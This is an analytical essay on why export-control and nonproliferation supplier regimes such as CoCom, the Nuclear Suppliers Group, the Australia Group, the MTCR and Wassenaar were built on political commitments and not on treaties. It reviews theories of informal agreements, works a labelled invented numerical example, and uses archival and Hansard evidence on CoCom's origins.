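# Why states chose political commitments over treaties for export-control and nonproliferation regimes

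## The regimes and the legal forms that were open to them

Since 1949 the main exporting states have coordinated their controls on weapons and sensitive technology through supplier regimes. The members of these groups agree on common export rules and apply them through national laws. The principal regimes have been CoCom, the Zangger Committee, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement. None of them has a founding treaty. Many of these governments signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the same decades, so their preference for a looser form in export control needs explaining.

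An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Each government keeps a control list of items that need a licence, and most entries specify a technical threshold. A toxic-gas monitor, for instance, needs a licence only if it can detect chemical warfare agents at very low concentrations. Many entries are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, so officials approve or refuse sales depending on the buyer. Governments can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they learn that it is probably going to a weapons programme.

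One country's refusal to sell achieves little if another country sells the same item. In 2022 the United States considered controlling automated peptide synthesizers, which build chains of amino acids for drug research and could also make toxins. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the agency in the US Department of Commerce that licenses dual-use exports, reported a common objection that if the United States acted alone, customers would buy from Europe instead, where the machines were unrestricted.

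Supplier regimes exist to close that gap. Their members also try to prevent undercutting, in which one member sells a buyer an item that another member has refused to sell to that buyer. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann 2019), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the usual pledge to consult another member before approving an export which that member has denied. Wassenaar requires only that the seller inform the member that refused. Brockmann writes that controls raise the cost of a weapons programme and allow more time for diplomacy, but will not stop a determined state with some industry of its own.

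### The six regimes

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) ran the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. *Multilateral export controls*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, traces CoCom to a 1949 plan by the United States, Britain and France. The paper puts its eventual membership at 17 countries, including most of NATO, Japan and Australia. CoCom kept separate nuclear, munitions and industrial lists and closed on 31 March 1994.

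The Zangger Committee dates from 1971, a year after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force. It maintains a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment that suppliers should export only under international inspection. The list leaves out dual-use items, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has since become more prominent than the committee.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear exports and dual-use items that could support a weapons programme. It has 48 members, including Russia and China. Seven suppliers formed it after India's 1974 nuclear test, but sources differ on the founding date. Brockmann gives 1974, the Elcano Royal Institute gives 1975, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Multilateral Export Control Regimes* gives 1992. The 1992 date probably reflects the group's long inactivity after 1978 and its adoption of dual-use rules in 1992.

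Fifteen states formed the Australia Group in 1985, after UN investigators found that Western suppliers had provided materials for chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War. It now covers biological weapons as well. Its members are 42 countries and the European Union. Russia and China are not members.

The seven largest industrial democracies created the MTCR in 1987 to restrict missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear weapons, and later widened it to cover delivery of chemical and biological weapons. Its 35 members, including Russia and India, have promised to refuse nearly all exports of systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

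Wassenaar replaced CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional arms and related dual-use items. It began with 33 states, among them Russia and other former targets of the CoCom embargo. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 states, including India but not China.

In 2019 thirty states belonged to all four of today's main export-control regimes (the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group, the MTCR and Wassenaar), and most of the thirty were Western industrial countries.

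### How a regime decision becomes law

One or more members must formally propose any change to a regime's list. Changes require consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. According to Brockmann, a change usually takes two to four years from proposal to completion, though members sometimes move faster when they agree that a matter is urgent. Deletions follow the same process. In December 2025, for example, Wassenaar's members removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance.

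The peptide synthesizer went through the whole process. In a notice published on 13 September 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether and how to control it. The Bureau was concerned that newer machines could build chains of more than 100 amino acids, the length of most protein toxins already on the American list. One respondent said that, with a minor exception, making toxins this way was not viable. The Bureau conceded that current machines could make only the shorter toxins, but believed they could make enough of those to kill people. Its draft rule of April 2023 covered automated machines that could build chains longer than 75 amino acids and produce 100 milligrams at 75% purity in a single run.

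The Australia Group's members agreed by consensus to control peptide synthesizers at their 2024 plenary meeting in Paris. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) made the decision American law on 23 December 2024, some 27 months after the first notice. The final rule dropped the thresholds for peptide length and purity and covers any partly or fully automated synthesizer that can make at least one millimole of peptide. The Bureau received no comments on the April draft, so the new wording probably came from talks with other governments.

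The European Union, which revises its common list annually, took almost another year to add peptide synthesizers. They were added in the edition published on 14 November 2025, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* notes. The regulation containing the list is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", according to the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025).

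The rules that followed from the Paris decision bind every exporter in the United States and the EU, so a company that ships a listed synthesizer without a licence breaks the law. The decision itself placed no legal duty on anyone, and a government that never lists the machine has only broken a promise to its partners.

Legislatures have a small role, limited to domestic regulation. Congress did not vote on the synthesizer rule. In the EU, the Council and the Parliament get two months to scrutinise each new list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). British ministers put regulations before Parliament. In *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expected the 2025 regime decisions to become law in early December 2026.

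### Five forms a founder could choose

A treaty is a written agreement between states, binding under international law whatever its title. A state commonly accepts one by ratification, a formal act that often follows a vote in its legislature. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must first consent. If a party breaks a treaty, the others are legally entitled to claim reparation or, in serious cases, to suspend their own performance.

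In American practice, an executive agreement is a binding international agreement made without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. The president concludes it on his own constitutional authority or with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Under international law it is as binding as a treaty. This complicates the most familiar explanation for the regimes' form, which is that presidents wanted to avoid the Senate, because they could have avoided the two-thirds vote and still made a binding agreement.

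A political commitment is a promise that governments make to each other and intend to keep, but it creates no obligation under international law. Governments can publish it, as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement did with their founding document, the "Initial Elements" of 1996. A government that breaks it faces political penalties such as protest, retaliation and a loss of trust.

Governments can also make such a promise and keep its terms secret, as CoCom's members did.

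States can also promise nothing and run parallel national policies, each announcing its own rules and watching whether the others do the same. Some states outside the regimes still do this. The online course chapter *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* counts three non-members that have declared that they follow the MTCR's rules. It also happens within the regimes. SIPRI reports that when Russia vetoed several additions to Wassenaar's lists, a growing number of states and the EU adopted controls on the items anyway.

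Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has also legally obliged every state to maintain controls over materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution has no control list of its own, so governments and the regimes still work out which items to control.

### Binding, public, open

Whether a deal is binding, whether its text is public, and who may join are three separate choices, though arguments about the regimes often conflate them. The familiar combinations are a binding, public treaty open to all and an informal, secret arrangement with restricted membership, but others exist.

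| Arrangement | Binding under international law? | Text public? | Who may join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Yes | Yes | Any state |
| North Atlantic Treaty (1949) | Yes | Yes | European states that all members invite |
| Treaty of London (1915), which brought Italy into the First World War | Yes | No | The four signatories only |
| Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles (2002) | No | Yes | Any state |
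| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | No | Yes | States that meet set criteria, if no member objects |
| CoCom (1949) | No | No | States acceptable to the members |

Secret treaties have become harder to defend since 1945, because the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties for publication and bars them from invoking an unregistered one before UN bodies. Treaties with closed membership remain ordinary. A regime that is formally open can also be hard to join in practice. Wassenaar describes itself as open "on a global and non-discriminatory basis" to states that meet its criteria, but it decides everything by consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also works by consensus, and China blocked India's application in 2016.

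The present regimes are less secretive than CoCom, which did not publish its agreed lists and left exporters to work from their own governments' regulations. Today the lists are public. Wassenaar's are on its website, and the EU's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) points readers to the published lists of the MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar. Members keep their discussions and licensing information private. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* states that "deliberations are kept in confidence", and members of all the regimes privately exchange notices of refused licences and intelligence about buyers. Brockmann interviewed 12 current and former delegates and officials for his study and could name none of them.

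### What governments are supposed to gain

Writers on the regimes usually credit the political form with five advantages.

1. No ratification. Ministers or officials can agree to a political commitment and start applying it without waiting for a legislature. An executive agreement also avoids the Senate's two-thirds vote, though it leaves the United States legally bound.

2. Fast revision of lists. Members can change an entry at a meeting, with no treaty amendment to negotiate and ratify. The consensus rule pulls the other way, and a treaty can include a quicker procedure for its technical annexes.

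3. Secrecy. Governments can discuss suspect buyers, refused sales and intelligence without exposing sources or showing a smuggler where the gaps are. For the current regimes this argument covers the meetings and the licensing data and does not extend to the lists.

4. Selective membership. Suppliers can begin with the few states that matter and keep out those they distrust. A treaty with restricted accession would allow the same, so the advantage has to lie in how easily or quietly an informal group can do it.

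5. Deniability, a government's ability to say that it made no agreement, or that a decision was purely its own. Wassenaar's rules make each export decision the "sole responsibility" of the member that takes it. A minister who turns down an important customer can therefore present the refusal as national policy, and a minister who approves a sale that the allies dislike can point to the same clause.

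## What theories of informal agreements predict

Most of the supplier regimes have all five advantages that writers attribute to political commitments, so listing the advantages cannot show which ones mattered to the founders. Since about 1990, political scientists and lawyers have tried to work out when a government should prefer a legally nonbinding promise to a treaty. Their explanations overlap but make different predictions about who would have objected to a treaty and why.

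### Lipson: promises that are harder to see

The modern debate starts with Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*. Governments have no court that can reliably force another state to keep its word. They make their promises more believable by staking their national reputation on them, in a form that everyone recognises as a treaty. An informal agreement stakes less, and Lipson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, gives four reasons why a government might want that:

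1. It avoids a formal and visible national pledge.
2. It avoids the political obstacles of ratification.
3. Officials can reach it quickly and quietly.
4. The parties can modify it later, or even renounce it.

Governments use informal agreements for major matters as well as small ones. Lipson points out that the United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis with one.

His notes on SALT II give an example of such a promise. The United States signed this treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1979 but never ratified it. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would do nothing to undermine the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. President Reagan disliked SALT II, and his administration argued about the announcement for another year before he publicly backed it in May 1982. He repeated the pledge in June 1985, but accused the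 Soviet Union of testing a prohibited missile and reserved the right to respond in proportion. Reagan could continue the restraint without asking the Senate to vote on a treaty he had attacked, and he could add a condition by issuing a statement.

Lipson's account is difficult to apply to supplier regimes because his "informal" agreements range from oral deals to detailed executive agreements, which are legally binding. His reasons can therefore explain why a president avoids a treaty without explaining why the president chooses a promise with no legal force.

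A state can also have some of the four reasons without the others. Wassenaar's members published their founding document, so they can hardly have wanted to hide their pledge, though they may still have wanted to avoid ratification. Twenty years after Lipson wrote, Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of his ideas.

### Abbott and Snidal: credibility at a price

Writers on this subject often distinguish "hard" from "soft" law. Kenneth Abbott, Duncan Snidal and three colleagues defined the terms in an essay that Simmons and Steinberg (2007) reprint in *International Law and International Relations*. Their definition uses three criteria: obligation (whether a rule legally binds the state), precision (how exactly it defines the required conduct) and delegation (whether a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply it). Hard law is binding and precise, and delegates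 authority to a third party. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these criteria.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that a hard commitment is more credible than a soft one because a state that breaks it faces worse consequences. But hard commitments also take longer to negotiate and leave governments less freedom afterwards. States can therefore be expected to choose a softer form when they value the added credibility less than the time and freedom they would give up.

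Supplier regimes are an unusual kind of soft law. They impose no legal obligations and delegate almost no authority, but their control lists are extremely precise because exporters and customs officers have to apply them. The founders built flexibility into the rules on when to refuse a sale, which each member applies at its own discretion.

Technical uncertainty makes a binding commitment riskier. A government that binds itself to a list of thresholds does not know which machines will matter in ten years, or which of its own companies will make them. If Abbott and Snidal are right, then the faster a technology changes, the more its suppliers should prefer an agreement they can easily revise. Treaty annexes with a quick amendment procedure would weaken that preference.

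### An invented example

The following example puts numbers on the trade between a quick start and a durable agreement. All the figures are invented.

A group of suppliers can negotiate a treaty or make an informal deal. The treaty has a 60% chance of ratification. If ratified, it takes effect after 4 years and then yields 10 units of benefit a year. The informal deal starts at once and yields 7 units a year, but after each year it has a 10% chance of ending permanently.

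Over 10 years the treaty can operate for 6, so its expected total is:

0.6 × 10 × (10 − 4) = 36

The informal deal certainly operates in year 1. The chance that it is still running is 0.9 in year 2, 0.9² (or 0.81) in year 3, and so on. Its expected total is:

7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = 70 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 46

Over 20 years, the treaty's total rises to 0.6 × 10 × 16 = 96, while the informal deal's total rises only to 70 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 61.

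| Years counted | Treaty | Informal deal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 28.7 |
| 10 | 36.0 | 45.6 |
| 12 | 48.0 | 50.2 |
| 13 | 54.0 | 52.2 |
| 20 | 96.0 | 61.5 |

The treaty overtakes the informal deal between years 12 and 13. The gap then keeps growing because the treaty adds 6 expected units every year, while the informal deal's total stays below 70.

Suppose instead that the suppliers could use a binding agreement that was certain of approval and came into force after one year, as an American executive agreement might. By the end of year 3, it would be ahead of the political commitment, with 20 units against 19. So speed would be a poor reason to avoid a binding agreement if all the governments involved had a quick route to one.

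The informal deal does much better if its chance of ending each year is 2% instead of the 10% assumed in the example. It then stays ahead until sometime between years 31 and 32. The comparison therefore depends on how long informal bodies actually last, which a later section examines.

Ageing lists matter even more. If nobody can update the treaty's list, and the treaty's yield therefore falls by 10% a year from the day it comes into force, it never catches up with an informal deal whose members keep their list current.

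The model leaves out a good deal:

- The suppliers could do both, starting with the informal deal while their legislatures considered the treaty.
- A unit in year 15 counts for as much as a unit in year 1. Ministers are unlikely to see it that way. One who expects to leave office after four years gets nothing from the treaty and about 24 units from the informal deal.
- The yields of 10 and 7 assume that legal force makes states behave better, which is one of the points in dispute.
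- The totals lump all the members together, so they hide who gains and who would rather have no agreement. They also ignore any cost to recipient states.
- Nobody ever breaks the treaty, and the end of the informal deal costs nothing beyond the lost benefits.

### Guzman and Raustiala: why states weaken their own promises

Guzman's *The Design of International Agreements* (2003) begins by comparing international agreements to business contracts. Two companies that had spent months negotiating a complex deal would not then declare it unenforceable. Governments routinely do this, even though international law gives them so few ways to make a promise believable that one would expect them to use them all.

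Guzman, a law professor, argues that states choose informal agreements because punishing a breach creates a net loss for the parties. When a company breaks a contract, it pays damages to the other company, so money changes hands but none is destroyed. A state that breaks an agreement loses some of its reputation and may face retaliation, but the state it wronged gains little or nothing from that. Treaty form, dispute settlement and monitoring all make a breach less likely, but they also increase the joint loss when one happens anyway.

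In symbols, let q be the chance of a breach, H the joint harm that the breach does, and L the joint loss from the punishment. The expected joint cost is:

q × (H + L)

A treaty lowers q but raises L, so it is the better choice only if the fall in q makes up for the rise in L.

A sale that helps another country build a nuclear weapon does enormous harm, so even a small reduction in the chance of one is valuable, which favours a treaty. But members of a supplier regime may expect that a government will sometimes want to supply an ally or an important customer whatever it has signed. If legal force would hardly change the chance of such a sale, a treaty would mostly make the dispute over the sale worse. Guzman's theory therefore fits the supplier regimes only if their founders thought a treaty would do little to prevent the sales that worried them most.

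The argument has weak points. States could write money damages into their agreements, which would remove the net loss, and Guzman acknowledges that he does not explain why they almost never do. He may also understate what the other parties gain when a violator loses its reputation. Members of a supplier regime deal with each other every year, and they benefit from learning which partners cannot be trusted with intelligence about a buyer.

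Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates an agreement's legal force from its depth, meaning how much it requires a state to change, and from its structure for monitoring and dealing with violations. Depth and structure are matters of degree, while an agreement is either legally binding or not.

A binding agreement can demand very little. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a treaty on nuclear warheads that, according to the White House, turned reductions the two presidents had already announced into law. In the anthology by Simmons and Steinberg, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that much of the good compliance with treaties comes from states writing treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of East–West commitments on security and human rights, had no legal force,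 yet some historians credit it with a part in the fall of communism in Europe.

Negotiators can trade legal force against content. A reluctant government might accept a long list of controlled items as a political commitment but insist on a short one in a treaty. Raustiala expects the states that would take on the deepest commitments to be the least likely to take part. A supplier outside the regime can sell what members refuse to export, so if members need a reluctant supplier to join, they can agree only to what it will accept.

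### Vabulas and Snidal: standing bodies without a treaty

The supplier regimes are more than agreements. They are also bodies that meet year after year, and Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal have built a theory and a dataset about bodies of this kind. In Vabulas and Snidal (2020), *Cooperation under Autonomy*, an informal intergovernmental organisation has to meet three tests:

1. It is a high-level association of at least three states.
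2. Its members share explicit expectations but have no formal treaty.
3. They hold recurrent meetings without a formal institution such as a secretariat.

Their first example of the definition is the MTCR, which describes itself on its website as "an informal political understanding". The third test excludes any body with a secretariat at a permanent address, even if it was not founded on a treaty. Wassenaar has a small permanent secretariat in Vienna, so it would not count as a pure case.

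In an earlier draft, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, Vabulas and Snidal (2011) list the attractions of an informal organisation. Members give up less autonomy, keep more flexibility, control what outsiders learn, and spend less on negotiation. The draft does not treat informality as second-best. It argues that states should set up a formal organisation if they need a strong central staff, but may be better off without one if they mainly need to talk and coordinate. Abbott and Biersteker (2024) make a similar distinction in *Soft Pooling*, arguing that states can take decisions collectively without handing authority to anyone. Adding an item to a regime's list by consensus is a decision of that kind.

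In their 2020 article, Vabulas and Snidal apply the theory to security, where governments guard their freedom of action most closely. Governments may be willing to publish a standard for nuclear exports but want to keep the information needed to apply it from buyers that worry them. An informal body usually takes no formal votes and leaves fewer records. Coalitions and technology also change quickly, which makes a long-term formal agreement harder to reach.

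The article counts 149 informal intergovernmental organisations created since 1815. About 32% of them deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of formal organisations. Snidal had helped write the earlier "rational design" scholarship, an attempt to explain the features of international institutions by the problems they have to solve. He and Vabulas later wrote that this work predicted states would choose binding, formal arrangements when the stakes were high. The security figures seem to show the opposite.

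Those percentages probably overstate the contrast. The coding rules put border management and asylum under security. They also follow an older dataset in treating energy as economic, so the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, does not count as a security organisation. The figures show that states often use informal bodies for security, but not why. Other scholars have argued that a formal organisation with a capable staff is the best place to keep sensitive intelligence. Vabulas and Snidal answer by pointing to the number of informal bodies in the nuclear field, but this answer is weaker because secrecy was not the only reason for creating them.

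Totals depend heavily on the definition. The political scientist Charles Roger counts organisations founded on non-binding agreements, including those with a small secretariat. In *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (2016), he finds that the number in operation rose from 31 in 1975 to 179 in 2005, when they made up about a third of all intergovernmental organisations. His 2005 figure is higher than Vabulas and Snidal's total for two centuries.

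The two projects also disagree about membership size. In the Vabulas and Snidal data, informal organisations average 24 members and formal ones 37, but Roger and Rowan (2022), in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, find the two kinds similar in size. These averages are therefore weak evidence that informality keeps supplier regimes small.

### Roger: which officials, and which state

Roger calls theories like those of Abbott, Snidal and Vabulas functional, because they explain an organisation's form by its usefulness to the members as a group. He accepts that usefulness plays a part, but argues that the problem an organisation addresses does not by itself determine its form, because regional bodies working on the same problem, such as money laundering, banking or measurement standards, differ in how formal they are.

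The functional predictions he summarises also conflict when applied to supplier regimes. High uncertainty, sensitive information and a small group all favour an informal organisation, while a strong temptation to cheat favours a formal one, which can report on its members' behaviour and perhaps punish them. Export control has all of these features. Each supplier would like the others to refuse a sale so that it can make the sale itself, and functional theory does not determine how much weight that temptation should have against the need for secrecy.

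Members may also punish each other informally. Koremenos's *What's left out and why?* looks for this in treaties by predicting which ones should contain formal punishments and then examining those that lack them. The same approach would make sense for supplier regimes. If a regime has no formal penalty for undercutting, researchers can check whether a powerful member provided an informal one, for example by threatening to cut off its own technology.

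Roger's theory has two stages. In the first, each state forms a preference that depends on who runs the talks. Elected politicians and the departments under them tend to want a treaty because it looks impressive at home and binds their successors. They settle for an informal agreement when too many people in their own country could block a treaty. Independent agencies, such as financial regulators, prefer informality from the start because it keeps legislators and diplomats from interfering in their work.

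In the second stage, the states bargain over the form of the agreement. If they want the same form, they get it. If they disagree, the result depends on what each can expect if the talks fail. A state that is satisfied with the status quo can hold out. A state that can go ahead without the others, or can threaten or pay them, can move the result closer to the form it prefers.

Only part of Roger's theory applies to export controls. The independent-agency explanation does not fit most supplier regimes, because foreign, defence and trade ministries usually run the negotiations and answer to elected politicians. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactor exports, is a partial exception. The rest of the theory concerns obstacles at home and bargaining power abroad, and it predicts an informal regime when a powerful government could not get a treaty through its own legislature.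 Roger tested the theory on 90 organisations, and a later section covers such tests.

After American opposition sank the planned International Trade Organization in the late 1940s, governments built up the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in its place. The GATT is one of Roger's main examples, and he classes it as an informal organisation. It had no organisational charter, but its tariff rules were legally binding. The case shows that a government could avoid a treaty its legislature disliked and still make a binding agreement.

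Power may also matter less directly. Koremenos cites the legal scholar Jacob Cogan, who argues that informal agreements give powerful states a larger role that no formal text could openly grant them. A supplier regime might do this by bringing together a few exporters without having to explain in a treaty why the rest are absent. Yet states do sometimes write inequality into law, as in the NPT, which allows only some of its parties to have nuclear weapons.

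### What evidence would separate the explanations

Between them, these theories offer five answers to the question of what decides the form of a supplier regime.

| What decides the form | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical uncertainty | Founders expected the list to date quickly and rejected a treaty for that reason | Regimes for slow-moving and fast-moving technology have the same form |
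| Difficulty of ratification | Officials worried about votes, and the governments with the most difficult legislatures pressed hardest for a political commitment | Governments that could easily ratify were just as opposed to a treaty |
| Need for secrecy | Governments feared publishing the text or registering it with the UN | Members chose to publish their rules from the start |
| The strongest state's wishes | The strongest state chose the form, and others gave way to threats or payments | The strongest state wanted a treaty and could not get one |
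| The least willing state's limit | A supplier the others needed refused a binding text, or accepted stricter rules in exchange for a non-binding one | No important supplier objected to a binding text |

The ratification explanation is the easiest of these to test, because ratification is harder in some countries than in others. A British government with a majority in Parliament can normally ratify what it signs, while an American president needs votes from the opposition. If ratification was the problem, the pressure for a political commitment should have come mainly from Washington. The files should also contain American officials' reasons for not using an executive agreement.

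The need for secrecy could explain why CoCom, which kept its rules confidential, had no treaty. It is a weaker explanation for Wassenaar, which publishes its rules, because a treaty body can also keep its discussions private.

The strongest state's wishes are harder to distinguish from the least willing state's limit. When the strongest state is also the most reluctant, the two predictions are the same. When they are different states, Roger's bargaining model suggests that the outcome depends on what the strong one was able and willing to do. If it could impose serious consequences for refusal, its preference should win. If it needed the reluctant supplier and could not move it, the reluctant supplier should set the terms. Successive drafts of a regime's rules would be good evidence, especially if a binding clause disappeared after one government objected. A record in which nobody proposes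 a treaty is more ambiguous, because the governments may all have preferred a political commitment, or they may all have known that one of them would refuse anything else.

Papers written before a government decided against a treaty are better evidence of its motives than speeches made afterward, because a minister defending a regime in public will talk about flexibility more readily than about a hostile Senate or a stubborn ally.

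Comparing the regimes can test the argument from technical uncertainty. The MTCR's central rule concerns a fixed range and payload, while Wassenaar's members have to keep its controls current as electronics change, yet both regimes have the same legal form. If the speed of technical change determined legal form, at least one of the slower-moving fields should have produced a treaty among suppliers. Chemical weapons offer a closer comparison, because governments control many of the same substances through both the Australia Group's lists and the schedules of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Since the technology is the same, something else must account for the difference in form.

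## CoCom and Wassenaar: what official files and parliamentary answers show

CoCom was the first supplier regime, and later ones adopted its informality, jointly written control lists and unanimity rule, as Michael Lipson (1999) points out in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*. (He is not the Lipson whose theory of informal agreements opened the modern debate.) The records suggest that Western Europe influenced CoCom's form more than Washington did. Several European governments doubted that the embargo was legal or worried about the reaction at home. The United States was the member that later asked for a treaty, even though its Senate made ratification difficult.

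### An embargo without a founding text

By 1948 the United States had begun to recruit its allies for a joint embargo. President Truman sent his commerce secretary, Averell Harriman, to Europe to win their cooperation, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Washington also gave European governments a list of goods, known as 1A, that it wanted them to withhold. In a February 1949 telegram, the State Department (1949) reported that Britain had drawn up its own list, covering 101 of the 161 American items. Before taking any action, the British wanted to discuss a common approach with the other governments that had received the American list. The first consultation, an informal one, took place on 17 January 1949.

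*Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), a report by a research agency of the US Congress, describes how CoCom was formed. Once the United States, Britain and France agreed on the general direction, they opened secret talks with other European governments. Several doubted that the proposed measures were legal, and many had policies of neutrality that membership seemed to threaten. The negotiators settled the framework in November 1949, and CoCom started work on 1 January 1950. Its first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out to protect their neutrality, but both cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

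CoCom rested on neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and the office doubted that CoCom's members had ever written down a founding understanding. Most likely they made a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow whatever licensing rules they adopted unanimously. They did write down many of their later rules. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), a note from the early 1980s that the agency released in 2008, describes a body of rules made up of the control lists, interpretive notes, administrative principles and established practice. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (Raanan, 1991) adds that members recorded their procedures as footnotes to the lists.

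Raanan, writing in a law journal, attributes the secrecy and informality to concern within NATO about the legality of a peacetime trade embargo. The concern had some basis in the UN Charter, which commits members to promoting economic progress, and in the GATT, which discouraged trade discrimination between its parties, including Czechoslovakia, a target of the embargo. But the embargo's defenders could cite the GATT's exception for a state's essential security interests. A treaty would have made the argument harder to avoid, because members would have had to register the text with the UN, where Soviet diplomats could have read and attacked it.

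The Office of Technology Assessment offered a related explanation, but only as a suggestion, taken from a conference paper that the political scientists Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre presented in 1979. If CoCom's work had attracted publicity, some members other than the United States might have had to withdraw, because of pressure at home or because the controls were incompatible with their own laws. Raanan's source for the legal doubts is a 1983 law review article. These sources are good evidence of what well-informed people believed about CoCom some thirty years after its founding, but weaker evidence of what the founders thought.

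The American files from 1950 are closer to the event, but they are mostly about how much to embargo. In May, Secretary of State Dean Acheson met the British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Robert Schuman. Martin (1950), in *Discussion of East-West Trade at London Meetings*, recorded the talks for the State Department. Schuman feared that "useless limitations", such as a ban on selling trucks, might ruin the German economy. The British delegation asked whether the American proposals amounted to a new policy of economic blockade or warfare, and Acheson urged them to judge each item on its merits and forget the labels. Martin's memorandum contains no argument about whether any resulting agreement should be legally binding.

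American departments also disagreed about how hard to push. In September 1950 the Commerce Department planned to refuse licences for 1A goods going to Western Europe unless the buyer's government promised, within a time limit, that it was not exporting the same goods to the Soviet bloc. The State Department thought this would damage the negotiations. It set out its objections in a paper that the National Security Council's executive secretary circulated that October, Lay (1950), in *East-West Trade*:

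- Governments would not enforce an imposed agreement as vigorously as one they had accepted freely, particularly where goods were passing through their territory in transit.
- Allies under coercion would not help to bring in Sweden and Switzerland.
- Refusing American exports would not stop Western Europe from selling goods it made itself.

The State Department proposed to get the best voluntary agreement it could before using pressure. If the allies had refused to control certain important items, the United States would then withhold American supplies of those items unless the allies gave assurances about their own sales to the East.

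The paper argues for consent, but states also consent to treaties, so it does not explain why CoCom had no treaty. Its point about enforcement is somewhat relevant. A government that resented the embargo could inspect cargoes carelessly even under a treaty, and other members would have had trouble proving it. If American officials believed this, they had little reason to work for a treaty.

An executive agreement would not have helped much either, because it would also have bound the European governments, and they were the ones that had legal doubts and wanted to protect their neutrality.

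### What British ministers told Parliament

Members of Parliament started asking about the embargo before CoCom existed. On 27 January 1949 John Platts-Mills asked who sat on the committee that supervised exports to Eastern Europe. Harold Wilson, then the minister for trade, replied that Platts-Mills was "mistaken in thinking that there is any such committee", according to Hansard (1949), the official record of Parliament. This was probably literally true, but Britain had begun consulting other governments about the embargo ten days earlier, and a British working party was going through the American list.

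The clearest example of deniability came on 25 April 1950, when CoCom had been operating for almost four months. An MP asked whether Britain and the United States had agreed on the types of goods that the two countries could export to the Soviet Union. Arthur Bottomley, answering for the government, said "No" (Hansard, 1950). Security controls were "a matter for decision by His Majesty's Government", he said, although Britain kept "in close touch" with the United States and its main partners in Western Europe. That answer would have been false if Britain had signed a treaty. Bottomley could defend it because Britain had no legal obligation, it issued its own controls, and the governments were still negotiating over the lists. In January 1951 he again described the controls as purely British, telling the House that strategic exports were "closely controlled" without mentioning any other country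 (Hansard, 1951).

Ministers treated the embargo on China differently. In May 1952 Peter Thorneycroft, who by then held Wilson's former post, declined to publish the complete list of goods that Britain would not sell to the Soviet bloc, saying that publication "would not be in the public interest" (Hansard, 1952). Yet the China list had been public since June 1951. Thorneycroft explained that the Soviet list was much more complicated, but the embargoes also had different foundations. A minister publishing the China list could cite the public UN resolution that the embargo followed. Publishing the Soviet list would have meant explaining who else had agreed to it, because that embargo rested on what *East-West Trade*, a *Spectator* article (Bareau, 1953), called an "informal, voluntary and, until recently, secret undertaking".

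By 1954 the government no longer hid the Paris talks. Thorneycroft described the committee in Hansard (1954) as an "informal consultative body of experts". He said that it never published its members' proposals, but that governments announced any decisions they reached after discussing them. His questioner, Stephen Swingler, complained that ministers kept praising trade with the East while saying that they had to go along with the Paris group. If Swingler was being fair, ministers had learned either to say that Britain decided for itself or to blame the allies for restrictions that British exporters disliked.

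The government disclosed more over the next few years. Later in February 1954 Thorneycroft gave the size of the lists in Hansard (1954). Besides arms and atomic materials, there were about 250 items that Britain would not sell to the Soviet Union at all, and about 480 for China. In October the government published the Soviet-bloc embargo list itself, according to Hansard (1956). By May 1957 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, was openly discussing the three lists for the Soviet bloc and the talks in CoCom's China Committee in Hansard (1957). But in Hansard (1956) Lloyd refused to give details of sales that the group had allowed as exceptions, and in Hansard (1958) another minister said that the lists Britain submitted to the Paris committee were "always confidential".

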